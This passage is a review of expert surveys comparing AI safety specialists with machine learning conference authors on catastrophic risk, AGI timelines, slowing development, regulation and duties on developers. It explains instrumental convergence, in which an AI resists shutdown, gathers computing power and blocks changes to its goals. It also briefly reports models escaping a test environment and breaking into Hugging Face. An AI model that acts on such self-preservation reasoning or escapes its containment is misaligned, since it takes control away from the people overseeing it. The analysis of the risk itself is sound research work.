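Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a much larger group of 272 experts. They used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the panel rated 24 risks, including discrimination, false information and AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

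The panel mixes safety specialists with experts in other fields, so it represents neither safety specialists nor conference authors. Many of its members are named as co-authors or in the acknowledgements, including Stephen Casper, who works on technical safety, Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist who studies misinformation, and Cameron Kerry, a specialist in privacy policy. Field also surveyed a mixture of safety researchers and other AI experts.

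The panel thought that if organisations and governments carried on as they were, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The mean estimate for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. Because "catastrophic" has a different meaning here, these figures aren't directly comparable with the conference authors' median of 10% for a catastrophe with no deadline, which looks far less pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues used the word for more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy.

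A million deaths would be about one in every 8,000 people alive today, and Hurricane Katrina alone caused more than $100 billion in damage. A panellist could be sure that AI-assisted cyberattacks will cause that much damage by 2030 and still see no chance of human extinction. Even in a scenario with practical safety measures, environmental harm and inequality each had more than a 10% chance of reaching the threshold, but hardly anyone expects either to end humanity in five years.

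Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms in their threshold may not be equally severe. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be comparable to more than 100 million deaths, not one million. Panellists may also have focused on the kind of harm that was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss. The 24 percentages can't be added up because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon would fit under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The study is good evidence that a broad group of experts expects serious harm from AI soon, but it contains no estimate that can be compared with those for extinction or disempowerment.

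### Specialists and conference authors side by side

The table pairs each specialist median with the closest ESPAI result. In cells with two entries, the first is for the specialists and the second is for the conference authors.

| Specialists | Conference authors | Outcome | Cause or condition | Deadline | Time between surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 survey: 10% | 2022: 5% | Extinction or drastic loss of potential / "extremely bad" outcome | Avoidable failures in developing, using or governing AI / HLMI | None / none | 2 years |
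| 2021 survey, first question: 20% | 2022: 5% | Drastic loss of future value / "extremely bad" outcome | Too little technical safety research / HLMI | None / none | 1 year |
| 2021 survey, second question: 30% | 2023: 10% | Drastic loss of future value / extinction or severe disempowerment | AI not doing what its deployers wanted / human inability to control AI | None / none | 2 years 5 months |
| 2026 meeting: 25% | 2024: 10% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment / much the same | Not stated / future AI advances | 2100 / none | 14 months |
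| 2026 meeting: AGI by 2033 | 2024: HLMI by 2042, FAOL by 2098 | Over 90% of 2025 roles / every task, every occupation | None / no major disruption to science | Not applicable | 14 months |

The specialists' figure is higher in all four risk pairs, by 5 to 20 points. But every pair has at least one difference in wording that should raise the specialists' answers. In the first three, specialists were judging a broader outcome, and in the fourth they could count catastrophes unrelated to AI. The real gap could therefore be smaller than the reported one in every pair.

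The 2100 deadline has the opposite effect, perhaps a strong one, since the specialists in 2020 thought a catastrophe within 50 years was only about half as likely as one at any time. But if most specialists now expect AGI in the 2030s, they may think the danger will come well before 2100, and the deadline would matter less.

The specialists' date is nine years earlier than ESPAI's date for HLMI and 65 years earlier than its date for full automation of labor. The 2026 meeting's definition of AGI is worded almost exactly like ESPAI's question about full automation, since both concern when machines could do each job "better and more cheaply than human workers". Part of the 65-year gap must come from the meeting's easier target of 90% of roles, and part from the different ways of combining answers. But the ESPAI team can't explain why its own two dates are so far apart, and until someone can,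 the nine-year figure is no more trustworthy than the 65-year one.

The spread of answers shows the difference in risk estimates more clearly than the medians do. In 2024, 26% of conference authors gave at least a 25% chance of catastrophe, so high estimates are common in both groups. Very low estimates are common only among conference authors. In 2022, a quarter of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, whereas the lowest answer at the 2026 meeting was 5%. Either self-selection or expertise could produce this difference.

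## Surveys that put the same questions to both groups

If safety specialists and conference authors answer the same questionnaire in the same month, a gap between their answers can't come from different deadlines, different definitions or AI models released between two surveys. It can still come from recruitment, since an organiser may reach academics through a mass mailing that nine in ten ignore, and specialists through a programme whose members all know each other. Sarma and colleagues list selection effects and framing effects as separate weaknesses of expert surveys. A shared questionnaire reduces only the framing effects, and it doesn't eliminate them, because "catastrophic risk" may mean extinction to one reader and a large cyberattack to another.

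Field (2025) compared the two groups' answers and found wide gaps on some questions and almost none on others, but the safety group probably had only seven people. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 with larger groups, but none of them consisted of safety specialists.

### Field's questionnaire

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those emailed had written machine learning papers for NeurIPS. Field also emailed about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers at the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, a summer programme that Field was attending and that funded the survey. Those fellows make up most of the safety group. Participants needed an accepted paper or at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning job.

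Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. They then read a short passage and rated the statements again. They also gave their views on when humanity should build AGI, defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Although "P(doom)" is in the paper's title, the published results contain no percentage estimates of risk, so they cannot be compared directly with ESPAI's estimates.

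The statements came from interviews in which the researcher Vael Gates presented AI experts with standard arguments for existential risk. Field used a language model to extract the experts' objections from 42 transcripts and turned the nine most common into statements. The table gives each group's average agreement before the reading, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the share of all respondents who agreed.

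| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | All who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 42% |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 57% |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 37% |
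| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 43% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 51% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 17% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 77% |

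Safety researchers and academics differ most, by 1.7 points, on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, and almost as much on whether people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. Safety researchers are also more inclined to think existing methods can produce AGI, which is consistent with the earlier dates specialists give for AGI in other surveys. Someone who thinks AGI needs a method nobody has invented has less reason to worry about it now.

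All three groups reject the statement that safety work wastes time, industry respondents most firmly, so doubts about catastrophe don't amount to hostility towards safety research. But the statement is easy to reject because it combines two claims, and someone who thinks safety work slows progress for good reasons would also disagree with it. The groups also gave similar answers on self-preservation drives. Field counts AI welfare as another point of agreement, but the safety researchers' average is a full point higher than the academics'.

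Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. These answers can be consistent because the second statement leaves open who is overstating the risks. An academic thinking of films or newspaper headlines can agree with it and still want colleagues to take the danger seriously, while a safety researcher thinking of research papers will probably disagree. This difference in reading could explain part of the 1.7-point gap, even though both groups saw the same words.

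Respondents chose among four options for AGI: never building it, building it "eventually, but not soon", building it soon but not as fast as possible, and building it as fast as possible. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry respondents were divided. The paper reports that "36" of them preferred rapid development, which must mean 36%, or five people, since the industry group had about 14 members. Preferences were also related to beliefs about control, with respondents who wanted AGI soon averaging 3.4 on the statement that we can always turn AIs off and those who never wanted it averaging 1.8.

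### Seven safety researchers

Field does not report how many people were in each group, but the published percentages allow a good guess. Of the respondents, 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% chose "other". The chart gives the total as 111, but no whole number of people out of 111 gives 66.3% or 9.3%. A total of 86 fits all four percentages, with 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. It is also close to the 87 people who, according to Field, continued past the reading passage.

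The safety group that rated the statements was probably even smaller, at seven researchers. All nine of its averages are whole numbers divided by seven. For example, 1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7. Eight people could not have produced an average of 1.57, because the nearest possible values are 1.50 and 1.63. The academics' averages fit a group of 55.

Even a group of seven can provide some evidence when its members agree. An average rating of 1.57 means that at least five of the seven safety researchers disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and an average of 1.29 means that none agreed that we can always turn AIs off. If individual answers in both groups varied as much as in the whole sample, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.9 points between the seven safety researchers and 55 academics on the "overstated" statement. The actual gap is almost twice that. By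 the same calculation, the gaps on turning AIs off, how far away AGI is, existing methods and AI welfare are also larger than chance would normally produce. But across nine statements, an occasional gap this large is to be expected by chance, and only the gaps on overstated risk and turning AIs off would pass a stricter test that allows for this.

These calculations wrongly treat the seven as a random sample of safety researchers. Most belonged to one fellowship, where they may have read the same material and discussed it with each other and with Field. The five MIRI staff in the 2021 survey showed that a few colleagues can hold very different views from the rest of their field. Field's results are decent evidence that these fellows were more worried than the academics who replied, but they don't reliably show how large the gap would be for safety researchers in general.

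### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Field's best-known finding is that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety. The familiarity scale had five points, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four of the eight terms came from machine learning courses: machine learning algorithms, logistic regression, empirical risk minimization and Markov random fields. The other four came from reviews of the safety literature:

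- the AI alignment problem;
- scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people;
- instrumental convergence;
- coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Suppose a company gives an AI system the goal of keeping delivery costs low for a year. The system can't do that if someone switches it off in March, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power and to stop anyone from changing its goal. A system built to prove theorems would have the same reasons, and nobody would have to program a survival instinct into either. If the argument is right, an off switch becomes less dependable as systems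 become more capable, because a capable system may find ways to stop people from using it.

The argument assumes that a system chooses its actions to advance a lasting goal. One of Field's respondents rejected this assumption for current language models, saying they have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". If future systems lack such goals, the argument does not apply to them. The statements about tools without goals and about self-preservation drives therefore cover much of the dispute.

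Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and among academics the figure was 70%. The figures for all respondents were 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, 58% for scalable oversight and 33% for the alignment problem. The paper's abstract states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well and another 16% knew a little about it. Safety researchers were less familiar than other respondents with the harder machine learning terms.

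Respondents who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

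However, the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that view. Some of this correlation may come from the safety researchers, who presumably knew the terms and were also the most worried. Only 20 to 26 respondents (23%) knew scalable oversight, and three or four of them (15%) agreed about turning AIs off. If all seven safety researchers were in that group and none of them agreed, the share among the others was a little over 20%. That is still lower than 41%, but with so few people the difference could be chance. Field's correlations pool all the groups, so they don't show whether academics who know the terms are more worried than academics who don't.

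Another problem is the choice of terms, which means the test mainly measures how much someone has read of one particular literature. In Field's survey, 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge and 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, so at least 14% accepted something close to the argument without knowing its name. Some terms are also better known than others. In the interviews that supplied Field's statements, 76% of participants had heard of AI safety in some form but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, according to *analyze transcripts*, an online analysis of the interviews. And coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal about what AI should aim for, not an argument that AI is dangerous, so it isn't obvious why knowing it should make anyone more worried.

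Concern could also lead researchers to become familiar with the subject, rather than result from that familiarity. In AI Impacts' much larger 2023 survey, ESPAI, respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Researchers evidently don't need to have studied the subject to take the risk seriously. But thinking about a topic is different from knowing its literature, and because answers cluster at 5%, the medians could match even if one group gave more high estimates.

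Field also divides respondents into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. This division is based on correlations between answers. For instance, people who think catastrophic risks are overstated also tend to think we can turn AIs off. These correlations would look the same if most people were somewhere in the middle. The whole-sample averages are between 2.7 and 3.4 on four of the five statements that Field uses to define the camps, which fits a broad spread of opinion at least as well as a split.

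### The reading experiment

A randomised experiment is a better test of whether the arguments change minds, and Field included one. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random:

- an excerpt on the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and the author of a leading AI textbook;
- a warning by Bill Joy that concentrates on technologies other than AI;
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner;
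- a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk and served as the baseline.

Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. After the reading, they agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance, and respondents reacted similarly to very different passages.

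Field thinks this shows that people hold worldviews that are hard to shift. It is equally likely that the experiment was too small to detect a change. If the 87 people who continued past the reading were evenly divided, about 22 had read each passage. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a comparison of two such groups would reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 points or more. A passage could have closed a third of the 1.7-point gap between academics and safety researchers, and the experiment might have missed it. The passages also took less than five minutes to read, while safety researchers may have spent years on the arguments.

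Some of the free-text answers show real disagreement. Two readers objected to predicting AI progress by extending past trends, and both compared it with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They had understood the argument and thought it was bad, which doesn't fit well with the conclusion that scepticism comes mainly from unfamiliarity. If the passages had so little effect because people's worldviews are firm, teaching them the terms would probably have little effect too.

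### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The older survey began in 2012, when few machine learning researchers discussed catastrophic risk. Müller and Bostrom sent one short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups and received 170 responses. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much easier target than ESPAI's, and superintelligence as a machine that greatly outperforms every human in most professions. They also asked a five-outcome question like ESPAI's, whose worst option was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

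| Group | Responses | 50% chance of HLMI by (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
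| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

AGI conference attendees expected HLMI ten years earlier than the most-cited researchers did. On average, they gave a 24% probability to an existential catastrophe, compared with 8% among the most-cited researchers, and 28% to an "extremely good" outcome, compared with 20%. The attendees put 52% on the two extremes combined and the most-cited researchers 28%, so the groups disagreed about how large HLMI's effects would be as well as whether they would be bad.

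Most of these attendees were not safety specialists. One of the two conferences dealt with the impacts and risks of AGI, but only 7 of the 111 people attended only that one. The others had attended a conference for people who thought AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence, and the vast majority did technical work. Müller and Bostrom also asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and 46% of AGI attendees but none of the most-cited researchers included whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's workings in software.

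The philosophy conference results are hard to explain by dates alone. Attendees were often critical of claims about easy progress in AI, and their median date was only two years earlier than that of the most-cited researchers, yet their estimate for an existential catastrophe was more than twice as high. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but by their own account most AGI attendees belonged in the technical group.

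Members of the two more worried groups had also attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, so they knew who was asking. Their response rates were 65% and 49%, compared with 29% and 10% for the other groups. The invitation also mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, and people who thought the subject was foolish had good reason not to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote talk at the philosophy conference, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire".

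Müller and Bostrom tried to measure this problem by pressing 28 randomly chosen non-respondents for an answer, and three gave one. Two of the three were among the most-cited researchers, and they expected HLMI earlier than their group's average. Müller and Bostrom had feared the opposite, but two answers are too few to settle the matter.

The overall results depended heavily on who was invited. AGI attendees supplied 42% of the responses, and respondents on average put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18%. Weighting the four groups equally would have lowered that to 14%. The most-cited researchers' figure was 8%, the closest of the four to what a survey of leading researchers would normally find.

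### Newer surveys with other groupings

Field's survey appears to be the only one from 2025 or 2026 that reports safety researchers' results separately from those of other AI researchers, and it covers seven safety researchers. Newer studies divide their participants in other ways or not at all.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, grouped researchers by employer. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025, using the same interview guide for everyone. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. This may be because company researchers had seen internal progress that academics had not, or because people who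 expect rapid progress prefer to work at those companies.

The way participants were recruited probably made the whole group more receptive to the topic. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement. They found ten more through recommendations and through contacts from MATS, a training programme in alignment research. The academics in this study are therefore not typical conference authors, and a random sample might have been even more sceptical.

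In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers to name the main danger of the next ten years. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French press report, 37.9% chose malicious use, 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power and economic disruption, and fewer chose alignment problems. The report gives results only for the whole group, so a reader can't tell whether any safety researchers among them ranked the dangers differently.

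The largest recent survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), asked 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 for their single greatest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 4% named alignment and control, 7.1% the effect on jobs and 10.6% malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. But they compared answers by gender, sector and attitudes such as optimism, not by whether respondents worked on safety, so their results don't show whether safety researchers would have answered differently. If 2% of respondents worked on safety, a question about research area would have identified about 85 of them, more than answered the specialist surveys of 2020, 2021 or 2026.

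## Regulation, the pace of development and safety practices

Researchers who publish at machine learning conferences and safety specialists probably differ less on whether AI needs more safety work than on how likely a catastrophe is. They seem further apart on how fast AI should develop and whether companies should release powerful models openly. These comparisons are tentative because hardly anyone has asked both groups the same policy question, and survey organisers seldom tell respondents about a policy's drawbacks.

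A researcher's strong support for safety research, slower development, government regulation or duties on developers is weak evidence that they support the other three. For example, a researcher can want both more safety research and faster progress. Another may think that every company should test its models for dangerous abilities but oppose a law that requires it.

### More safety research

Portfolio reports that 72% of conference authors in ESPAI's 2024 round wanted more or much more AI safety research. Grace and colleagues report earlier figures of 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Only the increase between 2016 and 2022 is clearly larger than chance would produce, and the 2022 round closed almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

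Opinion may have shifted even earlier. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang et al., 2021) reports a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two leading conferences. Of the 2,652 people invited, 524 took part, and a strong majority of them already thought that safety research should have a higher priority.

ESPAI defines safety research broadly, as any AI research that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than to make them more capable. Work on biased hiring software and work on keeping control of a superhuman system would both qualify. In 2023, AI Impacts added bias as an example for half of the respondents, and this did not change their answers. A researcher who finds the idea of extinction absurd can still want more safety research in this sense. In the 2023 survey, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were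 due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

Support is weaker when respondents have to compare a safety problem with other work. AI Impacts gave them a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. One reason may be that 57% thought it was harder than other problems, and working on an important problem can be a poor use of time if nobody knows how to make progress on it.

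No survey of safety specialists seems to have included ESPAI's question about research priorities. Specialists would predictably favor more safety research, since few people build a career on work they think already gets enough attention. They disagree more about which safety work to expand. For example, the safety leaders polled in February 2026 wanted extra resources spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power rather than on preventing takeovers by AI systems. However, they were choosing among safety problems, so their answers can't be compared with the conference authors' 72%.

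### Slower development

Conference authors were evenly split when AI Impacts asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future".

| Preferred rate of progress | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% | about 25% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Somewhat or much faster | 39% | 34% |

The share who preferred much slower progress nearly doubled, but the total share who preferred slower progress stayed at about a third. The main change was a five-point drop in support for faster progress. Different people answered each year, so this is at most weak evidence that enthusiasm for faster progress has declined.

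AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes a common objection to slowing down, that a careful company or country would fall behind a careless one. Support for a slowdown by a single country could therefore be well below 34%. AI Impacts also asked what would make people hopeful, not what governments should do. Someone who would feel better about slower progress may not trust any government to bring it about.

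O'Donovan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed. Someone happy with the current speed would also disagree, so disagreement doesn't imply a wish to slow down. The result is compatible with ESPAI's even split.

Just over half of these researchers thought that AGI was inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues found that those who did were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5%, compared with 1%). Taking AGI seriously is evidently not enough to make a researcher want to delay it, although most of the few safety researchers in Field's survey did want to.

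The October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers appears to show much more support for slowing down, but it is too weak to establish a change. According to Playtech, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI systems, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. The first two shares add up to 54.9%, or about 56 people. Even for a random sample of this size, the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 65%, so it may not be a majority. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of respondents in a survey, apparently the same one, favoured "slowing or stopping" development, though "stopping" is a strong word for a temporary pause.

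Besides having loose entry criteria, the poll included people who work on alignment, so its respondents don't cleanly represent either conference authors or safety specialists. It also covered only the most advanced systems, while ESPAI's question covered AI progress in general. Researchers may well have become more cautious after the security incidents of summer 2026, but it would take a new ESPAI round to show this.

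### Why signatures do not measure opinion

In one of those incidents, which OpenAI revealed in July 2026, the company's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The incident led employees of the leading AI companies to publish a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* (2026) reports that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

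The letter requests the means to slow AI development, not a slowdown itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if slowing down ever becomes necessary. Someone content with the current pace could therefore sign the letter as a precaution. Information Age, which counts more than 1,250 signatories, instead describes the letter as begging the government to slow AI development.

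The signatories' own statements show differences in their views that a count of signatures does not capture. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and thought that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Kim Stachenfeld, a research scientist at Google, made the milder point that it is important to understand the consequences of a technology used on a massive scale.

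A petition also records only support. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed with it, never seen it or preferred to keep their views private. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign, but in an interview published the same day he suggested that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, so counting non-signatories as opponents would misclassify him. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did sign, which may have made his staff more comfortable signing or put pressure on them to do so.

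The letter is good evidence that more than a thousand people at these companies, some very senior, were willing to publicly support preparations for a slowdown. It does not show what share of their colleagues agreed. It also does not represent the views of safety specialists in particular, since the signatories included OpenAI's head of research and Meta AI's chief scientist.

### Government regulation

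Surveys contain less evidence on regulation than on safety research or the pace of development. For its 2025 report, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States, found mainly through AI conference programmes, so the sample is closer to conference authors than to safety specialists. O'Donovan and colleagues note that these experts were more optimistic about AI than the public but shared its desire for more regulation. Just over half of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far.

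That shows which direction the experts prefer, but not which laws they would accept. One may want privacy rules, and another may want a licence for every large training run. O'Donovan and colleagues found similarly broad support when they asked whether regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people. Almost everyone agreed, but a researcher who wants no new laws could still want existing regulators to do this. When the researchers they surveyed named their greatest worry about AI, only 4% mentioned regulation, and that figure includes both people who feared too much regulation and people who feared too little.

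Support for regulation may also depend on who is in charge. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked conference authors how much they trusted various institutions to shape AI in the public interest. Respondents highly trusted international and scientific organisations, moderately trusted most Western technology companies, and had little trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. A researcher with these views might welcome international safety standards but oppose giving a defence ministry control over AI. The survey predates the founding of Anthropic and most current AI laws, so the ranking may have changed.

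The conference authors surveyed in 2019 did support firm limits in some areas. They overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. They were less opposed to other military work, particularly on logistics. A general question about regulation would not capture this distinction.

No survey of safety specialists seems to include Pew's question. In 2022 Rethink Priorities asked specialists whether possible goals for AI governance deserved funding, but a specialist can support a law and still think that money spent campaigning for it would be wasted. Most specialists in AI governance probably favour more regulation, since many of them work on designing it, but the size of any gap between them and conference authors is unknown.

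### Duties on developers

The most detailed evidence on what specialists want from developers is *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023). They invited 92 leading experts from companies trying to build AGI, universities and civil society organisations, and 51 replied. The experts rated 50 statements about what these companies should do. On average, they agreed with all 50. For each of these five practices, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly:

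- assessing a model's risks before deploying it;
- testing models for dangerous capabilities;
- having outsiders audit models;
- restricting how people can use models, for safety reasons;
- red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

With 51 respondents, 98% means all but one person. However, Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite, and many of the people they considered leading experts in AGI safety and governance had helped develop these practices or worked for organisations that promoted them. The result shows a consensus within that group, but a different set of invitees could have disagreed more.

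Respondents from the AGI companies agreed with the statements more, on average, than those from universities and civil society, although no single statement showed a statistically significant difference. This is surprising, because the companies would have to carry out the practices. Their staff may have been endorsing some practices that the companies already followed. The invited staff may also have worked on safety or policy and had more sympathy for such duties than their colleagues. Some respondents from outside the companies may have withheld agreement because they thought a practice was too weak, so their lower scores may not mean they wanted less from companies.

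The closest statement that conference authors have rated comes from the 2019 survey, in which a majority thought that machine learning institutions should review research for potential harms before publishing it. Like a risk assessment before deployment, this is a check before release. But it would affect the respondents' own work, whereas Schuett and colleagues' practices would apply to a handful of companies. Researchers may be less keen on a duty they would have to carry out themselves, so even a large difference in support would not show that conference authors care less about harm.

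More recent surveys have asked who should answer for the effects of AI. Two thirds of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey wanted the creators of AI systems to be held responsible for what those systems do in the real world. This could mean anything from moral blame to paying damages in court. The full report on that survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists among its findings that the public and AI researchers have different views on whose job it is to make sure people use AI safely.

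The 2026 Delphi panel of 272 experts also assigned responsibility for AI risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines this responsibility in three parts: an obligation to take the lead on a risk, the skills and resources to deal with it, and a causal role in the harm. The experts singled out the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and other governance bodies. A company could rank high because it can fix a problem it did not cause, though few people would call that being "held responsible". The judgement comes mostly from outside the companies, as Saeri and colleagues list only nine panellists from frontier AI companies, or 4% of those who named a type of employer.

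The groups are most likely to conflict over open release. O'Donovan and colleagues report that most of their respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed, on average, that AGI companies should not open-source powerful models unless they can show that doing so is safe enough. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and try to remove its safety restrictions, and the developer cannot take the copies back. Open release can therefore defeat the usage restrictions that 98% of the experts supported.

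Researchers have their own reasons to favour openness. Open models let academics examine and build on advanced systems without a company's permission, and most of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. But the two statements are not direct opposites, because O'Donovan and colleagues did not define "open source" or mention safety. A researcher could want openness in general and still make an exception for a dangerous model. To measure the disagreement, a survey would have to put the statement with the safety condition to both groups.

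### Agreement without a cost

In most of these questions, people can approve of something without giving anything up. Suppose 100 specialists and 100 conference authors all agree that outsiders should audit a model before its release, but only 80 of the specialists and 30 of the conference authors would accept a three-month delay for the audit. The groups disagree sharply about policy, but a survey that leaves out the delay would show 100% support in both.

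Questions of this kind therefore overstate support and can also hide differences between groups. When 98% of one group agrees with a practice, a second group cannot show noticeably more agreement, even if its members would sacrifice much more for it. The format of Schuett and colleagues' survey may also have raised agreement, because each statement described something companies should do to be safer, and some people tend to agree with any reasonable statement.

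O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% put designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Asking people to choose between two priorities is better than asking about one alone, but the word "acceptable" makes the first option hard to reject, and choosing it doesn't commit anyone to a particular delay or expense.

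O'Donovan and colleagues came closer to presenting a real trade-off by asking when AI companies should be allowed to train models on other people's text and images. Among researchers in industry, 43% thought companies should need the creator's explicit permission, compared with 47% of academics. Asking every creator would be very expensive for a company that trains on billions of pages. A sizeable minority in industry will therefore support a duty even when the burden is fairly obvious, though they would not bear most of it personally.

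*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum post, proposes that researchers pledge to make personal sacrifices to slow AI development if certain conditions are met. It argues that signing such a pledge would be a stronger statement than expressing a belief or supporting an open letter. This is right about those who sign, but the number of signatures would probably understate support for a slowdown. A researcher with a mortgage or an insecure visa might want a slowdown as much as anyone and still be unable to risk a job for it.

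### Whether the groups are closer on policy than on risk

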